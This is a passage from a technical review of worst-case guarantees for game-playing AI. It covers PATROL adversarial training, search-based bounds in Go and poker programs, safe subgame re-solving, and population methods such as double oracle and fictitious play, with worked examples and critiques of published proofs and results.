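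Other researchers obtain convergence by changing the game. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), on training models that grade steps of reasoning, warns that gradient methods may cycle or diverge if the game lacks a property called monotonicity, so their convergence can't be guaranteed directly. It therefore adds a regularisation term to each player's payoff. The regularised game has a unique equilibrium, which suitable methods approach at a linear rate. But a policy that is optimal in the regularised game may still be exploitable in the original one.

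### A population that must contain best responses

Even in a convex-concave game, the proof also needs p_u and q_v to be best responses among all policies. Otherwise it doesn't follow that training stops only when E is zero and that the two policies are then best responses to each other. Step 3, however, chooses p_u and q_v only from the population. Guo and colleagues say that with a "reasonable large K" the best response in the population is also the best among all policies, but they give no value of K and no argument that the population will contain such a response.

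With K = 1, each policy's strongest opponent is its partner. Both terms of E are then V(p, q), so E is zero from the start and any random pair would count as an equilibrium under the proof. A larger population can fail in the same way if its members become too similar. With two pairs in which every player shows heads 60% of the time, E is again zero. But the best possible player 1 policy would earn 0.2 a round against this player 2, and the best possible player 2 policy would win 0.2 a round from this player 1, so the true gap is 0.4.

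The experiments used K = 2. Guo and colleagues also trained with one and three pairs in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another, and tested the results against the same self-play policies:

| Pairs K | Player 1's win rate | Player 2's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 81% |
| 2 | 42% | 86% |
| 3 | 44% | 86% |

PATROL concludes that two pairs are enough. The comparison is reasonable evidence about playing strength, but it doesn't measure how close either population comes to containing a best response, because nobody trained a new attacker for it.

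The appendix describes the search slightly differently, with each policy's opponent coming from the other K − 1 pairs. When K = 2, there is only one candidate, and E can then be negative, although the proof assumes it cannot.

The argument that training cannot stop while E is positive is also incomplete. A suitable learning rate would always bring the policies closer to equilibrium, but if the rates shrink quickly enough, the remaining steps combined may be too short to reach it. No published critique appears to raise any of these points.

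### Seven small games

Guo and colleagues first tested PATROL on games whose equilibria they considered known. One was matching pennies. In the other six, player 1 chooses a number x to minimise f(x, y), and player 2 chooses y to maximise it. The last column below gives the equilibrium for the formula and ranges as printed:

| f(x, y) | Ranges | Reported equilibrium | Actual equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
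| x² − y² − 2x | x and y from −2 to 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x² + 2xy − 4y² + 10x − 6 | x and y from −50 to 50 | (−4, −1) | (−4, −1) |
| x² − 2y² − 2xy − 6x | x from −5 to 5, y from −4 to 4 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| x² + 4xy − 2y² + 24x | x from 0 to 50, y from −50 to 0 | (−4, −4) | (0, 0) |
| x²y² − xy | x and y from −2 to 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| x³ − 9x² − 2y²x³ | x and y from −50 to 50 | (6, 0) | None without randomising |

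In the fourth game, the reported x of −4 is outside the permitted range. The last game matters more because it is one of only two that are not convex-concave, and those are the games for which PATROL claims more than earlier methods do.

At the reported equilibrium of the last game, (6, 0), f is 216 − 324 = −108. Player 2 cannot improve on y = 0 while x is 6. But while y is 0, player 1 does better with any x below −3. For example, x = −50 lowers f to −147,500. So (6, 0) is an equilibrium only if the players are limited to small changes.

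No other pair of fixed numbers is an equilibrium either. With a single number, the lowest upper limit player 1 can guarantee for f is −108, by choosing x = 6. Player 2 can guarantee that f is at least −22,500 by choosing y = 1/√2 (about 0.71), which removes the x³ terms. Player 1 can guarantee the same value on average by randomising. If player 1 picks 50 or −50 with equal probability, the x³ terms cancel on average and f averages −22,500 whatever y is, so the value of the game is −22,500. Relative to that value, the policy x = 6 has an exploitability of 22,392, and y = 0 has an exploitability of 125,000.

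Guo and colleagues report that PATROL converged to the listed equilibrium in every game, so in the last one it would have converged to a pair of highly exploitable policies. The payoff is a polynomial, so it is smooth and differentiable, and the game is also a counterexample to Theorem 2 for policies that are single numbers. Misprinted ranges might explain both discrepancies. The reported points would be correct if x ran from −50 to 0 in the fourth game and from 0 to 50 in the last. The last game would then no longer be a counterexample, but it would be a much easier test because the range would exclude the trap at negative x.

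The comparison methods were fictitious play, self-play with PPO, and two variants of self-play. One variant always trains against the strongest earlier policy, and the other replaces PPO with A3C, an older algorithm. The two players in each of seven games made 14 cases, and no comparison method settled on a fixed policy in more than five of them. Fictitious play's failure in matching pennies is weak evidence against the method itself, since the players' average choices provably converge in that game when they calculate best responses exactly.

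### Win rates in six larger games

The larger tests used four games between simulated robots, a version of Pong, and StarCraft II. Besides You-Shall-Not-Pass, the robot games were Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shoot-out, and two wrestling games, Sumo-Humans and Sumo-Ants. Guo and colleagues ran every training process four times and averaged the results. The table gives player 1's win rate, with the method that trained player 1 named first:

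| Game | PATROL v PATROL | PATROL v self-play | Self-play v PATROL | Self-play v self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 24% | 42% | 14% | 18% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 56% | 85% | 44% | 45% |
| Sumo-Humans | 49% | 55% | 22% | 44% |
| Sumo-Ants | 50% | 54% | 41% | 42% |
| Pong | 51% | 52% | 47% | 50% |
| StarCraft II | 52% | 76% | 26% | 50% |

By these figures, PATROL was the better choice for player 1 against either opponent, and PATROL's player 2 held either opponent to a lower win rate. If each side could choose only between these two policies, both choosing PATROL would be an equilibrium in all six games. But some differences are only one percentage point, and the comparison doesn't cover policies outside the table.

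The results against the two variants of self-play were similar. The only exceptions by the same measure were in Kick-And-Defend, where the variants' player 1 policies won slightly less often against the variants' own player 2 policies than against PATROL's. PATROL's policies also lost less often than those of any comparison method to pretrained agents that other researchers had published, though no such agent was available for StarCraft II.

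The win rates reported for the wrestling games are hard to interpret because the two players' rates don't add up to 100%. When PATROL's two policies played each other in Sumo-Humans, player 1's win rate was 49% and player 2's was 72%, a total of 121%. In Sumo-Ants, the rates were 50% and 30%, a total of 80%. Counting a tie as a win for both players could explain the first total, and counting it as a win for neither could explain the second, but no single rule explains both if each pair of rates comes from the same set of matches. The paper doesn't say how it counts ties or whether the two players' rates come from separate sets of matches.

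This uncertainty leaves it unclear whether PATROL's two policies in Sumo-Humans could be an equilibrium. Judged by player 1's win rate, PATROL's player 2 is a stronger opponent for PATROL's player 1 than the self-play policy is. Judged by player 2's win rates, the self-play policy is stronger, winning 77% against PATROL's player 1 compared with 72% for PATROL's player 2. If player 2's figures are right, PATROL's player 2 was not a best response, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

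Ties and intermediate rewards can also break the zero-sum assumption. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* that many competitive games give both players the same reward for a draw, or add intermediate rewards to encourage natural movement. When that assumption fails, the equilibrium inequality no longer guarantees a minimum payoff.

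### Attacks on the trained policies

To test robustness, Guo and colleagues trained new attackers against each fixed policy. They used Gleave and colleagues' PPO attack and an action-deviation attack, which also rewards the attacker for changing the victim's behaviour. Training lasted 30 million steps in the robot games, 7 million in Pong and about 1 million in StarCraft II.

In five of the games, attackers won less often against PATROL than against the most robust version of self-play (p ≤ 0.04), though each test compared only four runs per method. In Sumo-Ants the p-values ranged from 0.53 to 0.98, so there was no evidence of a difference. Gleave and colleagues had already found this game hard to attack, because an opponent has few ways to influence what the victim observes.

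Attackers trained against self-play policies often won with strange movements, but those trained against PATROL's policies did not rely on such movements. When attackers trained against self-play faced PATROL's policies, they still behaved strangely, but PATROL's policies did not react to this behaviour.

Guo and colleagues also compared each new attacker with the policy's original opponent, which was trained in the same run. The attackers beat self-play policies more often than the original opponents did, but in every game their average win rate against PATROL's policies was lower than the original opponents'. Guo and colleagues treat this as confirmation that PATROL's policies have a guaranteed minimum level of performance.

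A simpler explanation is that the attacks were too weak. The original opponent is a legal opposing policy, so an attacker that does worse than it has not found a best response. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, PATROL's player 2 wins 76% of games against PATROL's player 1. An attacker that won only 70% would reveal less about player 1's weaknesses than player 2 already does. Starting the attacker from a copy of the original opponent would be a better test, because any improvement on that opponent would reveal an exploit.

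PATROL also took about 1.8 times as long to train as self-play, on average, in the robot games (41.5 hours instead of 24 in You-Shall-Not-Pass). Guo and colleagues gave all methods the same network sizes, learning rates and training iterations, but PATROL trained two policies per player. The experiments don't separate the benefit of choosing the strongest opponent from that of the extra training.

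Two further tests went beyond the theorem's assumptions. Guo and colleagues added intermediate rewards to You-Shall-Not-Pass, which made it non-zero-sum, and used the 2021 attack that Guo and Wu had designed for non-zero-sum games. PATROL's policies were again harder to beat than those from self-play.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) appears to be the only published test of PATROL by another group. Its attack acts through neutral agents, which are neither the victim nor its direct opponent. On a small StarCraft II map, the attack scored 0.82 against PATROL, and 0.98 after the attackers had retrained. The result doesn't contradict PATROL's theorem because the attack falls outside its two-player setting, as the paper acknowledges. But it does show that a two-player defence may provide little protection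 when a third party can interfere.

### The stated limits of the guarantee

Guo and colleagues don't promise a particular win rate. The guaranteed minimum varies from game to game, and they compare it to certificates for image classifiers, which guarantee some level of accuracy but not necessarily a high one. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, PATROL's player 1 wins only 24% of games against its own partner, so its guaranteed win rate can't be higher than that. If the pair were an exact equilibrium, the game itself would favour player 2, and no policy could guarantee player 1 more than 24%. But the low rate could also come from a weak policy, and the experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

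The proof requires a smooth, differentiable value function, which excludes some games where a tiny change in action abruptly changes the result. In wrestling, for instance, a slightly longer step can take a robot out of the ring. Randomising over actions often smooths out such jumps, because the probability of stepping out then changes gradually with the policy. Guo and colleagues leave non-smooth games and games between teams of cooperating players to future work.

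The PATROL paper also states that its guarantee doesn't hold for extensive-form games such as Go and poker because players in these games take turns, whereas players in a Markov game act simultaneously. It suggests replacing PPO with a method designed for extensive-form games, such as counterfactual regret minimisation, but describes the result as an empirical defence.

Turn-based games such as Go are a special case of Markov games, provided the state records whose turn it is and any history the rules require. Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore covers them when its other conditions hold. Poker falls outside PATROL's formal model because its players see different cards, while the model assumes that both players observe the same state. StarCraft II, one of PATROL's own test games, can fall outside the model too, since it normally hides most of an opponent's units.

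## Guarantees that come from search during play

Training methods like PATROL produce a complete policy before the game starts. Many of the strongest programs instead compute each move during play by searching through possible continuations. In games with full information, such as Go, unlimited search guarantees the value of the game, but no known bound is useful for the amount of search a program can do in practice. In games with hidden information, the program must also ensure that the moves it computes at different points together form one good policy.

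### Minimax search

Minimax search scores every finished game, then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among its successors if the program is to move, or the lowest if the opponent is. A program that searches every line to the end and picks the highest-scoring move is guaranteed at least the value of the game, however the opponent plays.

In a large game the search has to stop early and estimate the value of unfinished positions, usually with a neural network. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than e. Taking a maximum or minimum can't increase this error, so the score of each move is also within e of its true value. The program may overrate one move by e and underrate the best move by e, so the move it picks can be worth up to 2e less than the best one. Over n moves of its own, the program ends up at most 2en below the value of the game.

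This bound is a valid certificate, but it depends on the network's largest error, and developers normally measure the average. In a game where every position is a win (+1) or a loss (−1), an estimate with an error below 1 always has the correct sign. A network with an error below 1 in every position would therefore be a strong solution of the game. If the error reaches 1 anywhere, the bound doesn't rule out a single move that turns a win into a loss. A low average error doesn't rule this out either, because an opponent can steer play towards the positions where the error is large.

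### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, use Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising moves. Each simulation, or visit, has three steps:

1. Start at the current position and move down the tree, always choosing the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and an exploration bonus.
2. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it and estimate its value, with a network or by playing the game out at random.
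3. Include this estimate in the average of every move along the path.

When the search ends, the program usually plays the most visited move. In UCT, an early version of the method, the bonus is c√(log N / n), where N counts visits to the position, n counts visits to the move, and c is a constant. AlphaZero uses cP√N / (1 + n), where P is the probability its network assigns to the move.

Both bonuses for a move grow while the search visits other moves. With unlimited visits, the search therefore tries every move in every position infinitely often, provided P is never zero. The share of visits spent on inferior moves approaches zero, and the averages approach the minimax values. In a finite game, the search eventually finds perfect play even with a bad network.

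"Eventually" can be extremely late. Suppose c = 1, the winning move has P = 0.001, and its starting estimate is 0.5 below the average of the move that the search prefers. The winning move gets its first visit when 0.001√N exceeds 0.5, after about 250,000 visits to the position. Now suppose this move wins only if a second move of the same kind follows, and it looks 0.5 worse until the search finds that second move. The search must visit the position where the second move is available 250,000 times, and each of these visits reduces the first move's bonus, so the first position needs about 1.6 × 10^16 visits.

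Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, studied a chain of D choices. At each step the search can leave the chain for a reward that shrinks with every step, or continue towards a reward of 1 at the end. UCT's total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of visits in the long run. But UCT can need exp(exp(…)) visits to find the reward of 1 for the first time, where the number of nested exponentials grows in proportion to D.

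*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the proof and extends the analysis to AlphaZero's search. The search's regret on the chain can reach 2^(2^(D − O(log D))), where O(log D) grows no faster than log D. An exhaustive search would need to check only 2^D paths. A program could escape the bound by never revisiting finished lines, so the paper also covers an infinite tree that has none.

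The chain has no opponent, but a game contains the same problem wherever the opponent's replies are forced. Most positions are much easier, which is why tree search plays so well on average. An attacker can look for the hard positions, and some attacks on Go programs still work when the programs search very heavily.

### Why hidden information prevents isolated search

In a full-information game, the best move depends only on the current position and what can follow it. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a game called Coin Toss to show why this isn't true when players have hidden information. One player, the owner, sees a coin that has landed heads or tails with equal probability. The owner can sell the coin, scoring 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails, or play on and let the other player guess the side. If the owner plays on,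 they lose 1 if the guess is right and win 1 if it is wrong or if the other player forfeits instead of guessing.

If the guesser says heads with probability h, playing on is worth 1 − 2h to an owner with heads and 2h − 1 to an owner with tails. At h = 0.25 these values are 0.5 and −0.5, the same as the owner would get by selling, so the owner averages 0, which is the value of the game. If the two selling prices were swapped, the best h would be 0.75. The guesser's best strategy therefore depends on the selling prices, even though the guesser acts only after the owner has declined to sell.

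Poker programs often start from a blueprint, a policy for the whole game that developers compute in advance, usually on a simplified version of it. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint has the owner play on 75% of the time when the coin lands heads and 50% of the time when it lands tails. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits. The owner's best response to this guesser is to sell heads and play on with tails, which earns 0.5 on average.

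Unsafe subgame solving tries to improve the guesser's policy by assuming that the owner has followed the blueprint. Under that assumption, a coin still in play shows heads 60% of the time, so the search always guesses heads. An owner can exploit this by selling every coin that lands heads and playing on with every coin that lands tails, which earns 0.75 on average. The guesser's exploitability therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though always guessing heads is the best reply to an owner who follows the blueprint.

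### Safe re-solving

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) introduced a method that doesn't rely on such an assumption. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program records an alternative payoff, which is the most the opponent could earn with that hand against the existing policy in the subgame. It then solves a modified subgame:

1. The opponent receives a hand, with the probabilities that would apply if the opponent had tried to reach this point.
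2. The opponent either takes the alternative payoff for that hand, which ends the game, or enters the subgame.
3. If the opponent enters, play continues under the original rules.

The program plays its own side of the solution. It could have kept its existing policy, which limits each of the opponent's hands to its alternative payoff, so an exact solution must do at least as well against every hand. No opponent can gain from the change, so re-solving cannot raise exploitability.

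In Coin Toss, the alternative payoffs are 0 for heads and 0.5 for tails. If the guesser never forfeits, a safe policy needs 1 − 2h ≤ 0 and 2h − 1 ≤ 0.5, so h must lie between 0.5 and 0.75. The owner's best average payoff is then h − 0.25, which never exceeds the blueprint's 0.5.

A variant called Maxmargin picks the policy whose smallest improvement over any alternative payoff is as large as possible. It still cannot reach the optimum, h = 0.25, because an owner with heads would then earn 0.5 by playing on, above the alternative payoff of 0. This would do no harm, since the owner could earn 0.5 by selling anyway. Brown and Sandholm's "reach" methods therefore raise an alternative payoff by whatever the opponent gave up to enter the subgame. If selling ends the game, the results are:

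| Guesser's method | Says heads | Owner's best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 50% | 0.25 |
| Optimal policy | 25% | 0 |

At one point Brown and Sandholm give the optimal policy as 75% heads, which contradicts their earlier calculation and appears to be a slip.

Computers usually find only approximate solutions, which weakens the guarantee. The 2013 paper bounds the increase in exploitability by (m − 1)ε_S + ε_R, where m is the number of both players' information sets at the start of the subgame, ε_S is the old subgame policy's exploitability in the full game, and ε_R is the new policy's exploitability in the modified subgame. After the first three shared cards in Texas hold'em (the flop), each player has 1,176 possible hands, so m is 2,352. Even if ε_S were only 0.001 big blinds, the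 bound would allow an increase of more than 2 big blinds per game.

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability exactly in three shortened versions of no-limit hold'em. These are the results for their most detailed blueprints, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Game | Blueprint | Unsafe solving | Basic re-solving | Reach-Maxmargin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 9.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
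| Large flop hold'em | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 18.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 345.5 | 79.3 | 251.8 | 233.5 |

Unsafe solving gave the lowest exploitability in two of the games but increased it almost tenfold in the third. The safe methods improved on the blueprint every time, but they guarantee only that the resulting strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Their strategies were still highly exploitable in turn hold'em.

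### DeepStack

Full no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) built DeepStack to play this game without a complete blueprint. DeepStack re-solves the game each time it acts, then discards the solution. Between decisions it keeps only its own range, which is the probability of each hand it could hold given its past actions, and a list of values that limit what the opponent can earn with each hand.

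After its own action, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule and takes the opponent's values from the latest solution. After a new shared card, it removes impossible hands from its range and takes the opponent's values already computed for that card. After an opponent's action, it changes nothing, because its current values allow for the opponent's best action and so remain valid limits whichever action the opponent chose.

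To act quickly, DeepStack has to stop its search before the end of the game. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that giving each stopping point a single value works in chess but fails in games with hidden information. Suppose a search in matching pennies stops after the first player's choice. At equilibrium, heads and tails are both worth 0, so always choosing heads looks as good as tossing a fair coin. But the values would change if the second player knew the first always chose heads. DeepStack's network therefore takes both players' ranges as inputs and returns a value for every hand. Its solver, a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, queries the network again whenever the ranges change.

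Theorem 1 in the paper states that DeepStack's exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T. The supplement gives a fuller version:

exploitability ≤ (2d + 1) j ε + (d + 1) k / √T

- T is the minimum number of solver iterations for each re-solve and for the initial values.
- d is the number of re-solves.
- ε is the largest network error in any situation the search asks about. The error is the sum, over the opponent's hands, of the absolute difference between the network's value and the true value. If a situation has several equilibria, the closest one counts.
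- j is the number of subgames beyond the search's stopping points.
- k is the range of payoffs, multiplied by the number of information sets inside the search and by the square root of the number of actions.

The theorem uses the largest values of j and k over all the re-solves. Quadrupling the number of iterations, T, halves the second term, but no increase in T reduces the first.

With DeepStack's settings, the second term alone makes the bound useless. Payoffs range over 400 big blinds, a player has 1,326 possible hands at the first decision, and DeepStack considers five actions there. For these information sets alone, k/√T is about 37,500 big blinds at T = 1,000, but a player can lose at most 200 in one game. The first term also makes the bound useless, since j must be at least the number of possible flops, which is 22,100.

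Moravčík and colleagues reported an average Huber loss rather than ε. Huber loss penalises large errors less heavily than squared error does. On held-out random situations, the average loss was 0.026 pots after the fourth shared card and 0.034 after the flop. If they used the standard form, which takes half the square of any error below 1, these losses correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 0.23 and 0.26 pots. The comparison values were also approximate, because they came from 1,000 solver iterations with few bet sizes.

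Measuring the true ε was not feasible. The ranges are continuous, so there are infinitely many situations to check, and solving even one exactly takes a lot of computation.

DeepStack as built also departs from the theorem's conditions. Moravčík and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds when the search considers only a few bet sizes. In early tests, opponent values from self-play usually gave less exploitable policies than the best-response values in the proof, so they used the self-play values, although this choice has no theoretical justification. When DeepStack acts first in a betting round, it relies on an estimate of the opponent's range, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is wrong. DeepStack won an average of 0.492 big blinds per game over 44,852 games against 33 professional players, which is strong evidence of skill but gives no upper bound on exploitability.

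### Libratus and Student of Games

Libratus beat four leading specialists in no-limit hold'em by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. It normally followed a detailed blueprint for the first two betting rounds and solved subgames after that (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*). When an opponent made a bet that was missing from its model of the game, it computed a new response instead of rounding the bet to a size in the model. In a shortened game, this technique reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

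Libratus set its alternative payoffs to estimates of what the opponent would earn against σ∗, the least exploitable policy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. If every estimate is within e of the true value, Libratus's theorem guarantees a policy at most 2e more exploitable than σ∗. In Coin Toss, the correct payoffs are 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails, which force the guesser to play the optimal h = 0.25. With estimates of 0.6 and −0.6, Maxmargin gives h = 0.2 and the owner can average 0.05, which is below the limit of 2e = 0.2.

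The largest error e is again unknown for the full game, because finding it requires the values against σ∗. In flop hold'em, a blueprint from a game 0.02% of the full size was highly exploitable, yet its estimate of the full game's value was 35 thousandths of a big blind, close to the true value of 37. This suggests that value estimates can be much better than the policy behind them. But the game's value is an average over all hands, and the theorem depends on the largest error for any hand in any subgame.

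Even with perfect estimates, the theorem would not cover mistakes in the first two rounds, because σ∗ has the same mistakes. According to a note in the Libratus paper, the program also used unsafe solving when it first reached the third betting round, and safe solving only after that. The deployed program therefore had no certificate of its own.

*Student of Games* (2021) extends this approach to games with and without hidden information. The same algorithm plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a hidden opponent. Its soundness theorem shows that its play converges to perfect play as computation and the network's capacity to approximate values increase. The theorem does not give an exploitability figure for a particular trained network and search time. In Go and chess, measuring the network's worst error would require the true values of positions that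 nobody can solve.

### Soundness of online search

A program that searches during play may not follow a fixed policy. It can reuse earlier calculations or adapt to its opponent, so it may act differently when the same situation returns. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a worst-case guarantee for a series of games. A program is (k, ε)-sound if, over any series of at least k games, its expected average payoff against every opponent is at least as good as if it had followed a fixed ε-equilibrium policy. If this holds for a series of any length, the program is ε-sound.

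They show how sensible-looking decisions can fail this test in a version of matching pennies. After the first player secretly picks a side, a public random event puts the second player in situation A or B with equal probability. The second player then picks a side and wins if the sides differ. An equilibrium policy for the second player only has to play heads half the time on average across A and B, so "heads in A, tails in B" and "tails in A, heads in B" both qualify.

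Suppose a search finds the first of these policies whenever it is in A and the second whenever it is in B. It then always shows heads, so an opponent who also shows heads wins every game. Yet each decision, taken alone, belongs to an equilibrium. Šustr and colleagues call this property local consistency and prove that it doesn't guarantee soundness.

The problem affects Online Outcome Sampling, a published algorithm whose designers had claimed that it converged to an equilibrium as search time increased. The algorithm runs a separate search at each decision, focused on the current situation. In the matching pennies variant, Šustr and colleagues found that the individual searches produced policies with an exploitability of about 0.001, but the combined policy that the algorithm played had an exploitability of 0.17 after a million iterations. They had set the starting conditions so that the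 searches were likely to find different equilibria, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how often it would.

Global consistency requires all the decisions a program makes during a series to fit a single equilibrium. This is still not enough for the first game. Suppose a program shows heads in whichever situation it meets first, tails in the other, and repeats those choices forever. Its choices always fit an equilibrium, but an opponent who knows the rule wins the first game. Šustr and colleagues prove that such losses fade. After k games, the average payoff is at least:

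v − ε − |S|Δ/k

|S| is the program's number of information sets and Δ is the range of payoffs. Here |S| = 2 and Δ = 2, so the average loss over 100 games is at most 0.04. The actual loss is one game, or 0.01 on average.

Strong global consistency requires the program to follow one ε-equilibrium fixed before the series begins, and this is enough to make it ε-sound. Šustr and colleagues place DeepStack and Libratus in this category because safe re-solving keeps reconstructing parts of the same equilibrium. Their classification applies to the idealised algorithms, without the shortcuts the developers used in play.

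Consistency is easier to achieve in games with full information. A program is sound if each of its moves belongs to an equilibrium that is optimal in every position, including positions that the equilibrium's own play would never reach. An ordinary equilibrium isn't enough. Suppose a player can take a prize now or continue and take the same prize one step later. A policy that takes the prize now is optimal even if it would make a mistake at the later step, because it never gets there. A program that copies the decision to continue from one optimal policy and the later mistake from another loses the prize.

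These distinctions also determine how to test a program. If it gives the same action probabilities in a situation regardless of earlier games, a tester can query it in every situation, assemble the answers into one policy and compute that policy's exploitability. If earlier games affect the probabilities, the tester has to find the opponent's best response over the whole series of games. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) warns that this can require building an exponentially large game.

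## Population training and self-play in games too large to solve

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that methods like safe re-solving need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Texas hold'em has little hidden information, but in Stratego, a board game in which each player conceals the ranks of 40 pieces, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. Developers of agents for such games start from algorithms that provably reach an equilibrium in small games and replace the exact calculations with learning. The proofs then depend on how good the learned approximations are, which nobody can check in the large game.

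### Double oracle

Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, builds an equilibrium from a small collection of policies. An oracle here is a routine that returns a best response, and each player has one. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, set out the steps:

1. Give each player one starting policy.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which each player can choose only from the policies in their collection.
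3. For each player, find a best response in the full game to the other player's part of that equilibrium.
4. If neither response gains anything, stop. Otherwise add both to the collections and go back to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1, suppose both players start with rock:

| Round | Collection | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response | Exploitability |
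|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | None gains | 0 |

The algorithm always stops in a finite game, because each round that doesn't end the process adds a new deterministic policy, and there are only finitely many of those. If both best responses were already in the collections, neither could improve on the small game's equilibrium, and the algorithm would stop. When it stops, neither player can gain by switching to any policy in the full game, so the result is an exact equilibrium. The algorithm may stop without adding every policy. For example, a fourth move that lost to the other three would never be a best response, so double oracle would never add it.

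Other games do require every policy. Suppose player 1 writes down a string of k binary digits and player 2 wins by guessing the whole string. Player 1's only equilibrium policy picks each of the 2^k strings with equal probability, so an exact solution needs more than a million policies when k = 20. A good approximation needs far fewer. Once both players have the same 100 strings, player 1 can gain only 0.02 a game by switching to a new one.

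Zhang and Sandholm also construct games in which double oracle takes exponentially long even to approximate an equilibrium. In one, each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is exactly one higher. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest number, so one policy each would be enough. But the best response to any lower number is the next number up. If both players start at 0, each collection grows by one number a round, and until it includes the highest number, the current policy loses 2 to its best response, the largest possible loss. If players enter their numbers one binary digit at a time without seeing each other's digits, the number of states grows only in proportion to the number of digits, but with 30 digits double oracle needs about a billion rounds. Random starting numbers shorten this only by a constant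 factor on average.

In practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough for strong play. Zhang and Sandholm also mention two variants that provably finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game tree.

### Policy-space response oracles

In a large game, step 3 is too hard to carry out exactly. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead trains each response by reinforcement learning. It estimates the payoffs for the small game from sampled games between the collected policies.

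The stopping rule then no longer limits how much an attacker can gain. If the learner trains against rock and fails to discover paper, neither response gains anything, and the algorithm stops with a policy that loses every game to paper. If every learned response scored within δ of a true best response, stopping when the measured gain is at most ε would limit the true gain to ε + δ, apart from sampling error. But knowing δ requires an upper bound on what the best possible attacker can achieve, which is the certificate the developer was missing.

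The argument that the algorithm must finish also fails, because a learned response can be nearly identical to a policy already in the collection. Each round also takes a full training run, so developers usually stop when their computing budget runs out. PATROL has a similar weakness because it tests the policies in its population only against each other.

### Fictitious play and the average policy

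In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the opponent's past policies. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages converge to equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games. As in counterfactual regret minimisation, a player plays the average by drawing one of its past policies at random before each game.

The latest policy can remain fully exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock and change moves only when another move is strictly better against the opponent's past play, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times and then paper twelve times. The average policy over these 31 rounds contains 10 rocks, 15 papers and 6 scissors. The best response to it is scissors, which wins an average of 5/31, or about 0.16, per game. Scissors wins every game against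 the latest policy, which always plays paper.

*Neural fictitious self-play* trains one network towards a best response and another to imitate the average of past behaviour. Heinrich and Silver (2016) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* that the method reliably approached an equilibrium in a small poker game and was competitive with superhuman programs in a poker game of realistic size. The second result measures playing strength rather than exploitability.

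### Regularised self-play and the latest policy

Ordinary self-play skips both the population and the average, but its policies can cycle, as they do in matching pennies. Regularised self-play adds a penalty that damps the cycle. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses the next policy p in each situation to maximise:

E[u(a)] − α KL(p, m) − (1/η) KL(p, p_t)

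Here u(a) is the estimated value of action a, p_t is the current policy and m is a fixed reference policy, such as choosing uniformly at random. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term pulls the policy towards m with strength α. The third limits the size of each step, and a larger η allows larger steps.

With suitable step sizes, the latest policy converges in simple games, but to an equilibrium of the penalised game rather than the original. In a one-shot game with n actions and a uniform m, a player at this equilibrium can gain at most α log n in the original game by switching strategy, because no switch improves the payoff after the penalty and the penalty never exceeds α log n. For rock-paper-scissors with α = 0.05, this bound is about 0.055.

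A developer can reduce α during training to remove this error. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), from work by Julien Perolat and colleagues in 2021, instead solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy and repeats. Under ideal conditions, the methods guarantee results for different policies:

| Method | Policy that reaches equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Double oracle | A random mixture of the collected policies |
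| Fictitious play | The average of all past policies |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | The average of all past policies |
| Regularised self-play | The latest policy |

Using the latest policy is convenient with neural networks because averaging a long series of networks requires storing them all or training another network to imitate them.

### Exploitability in games with millions of information sets

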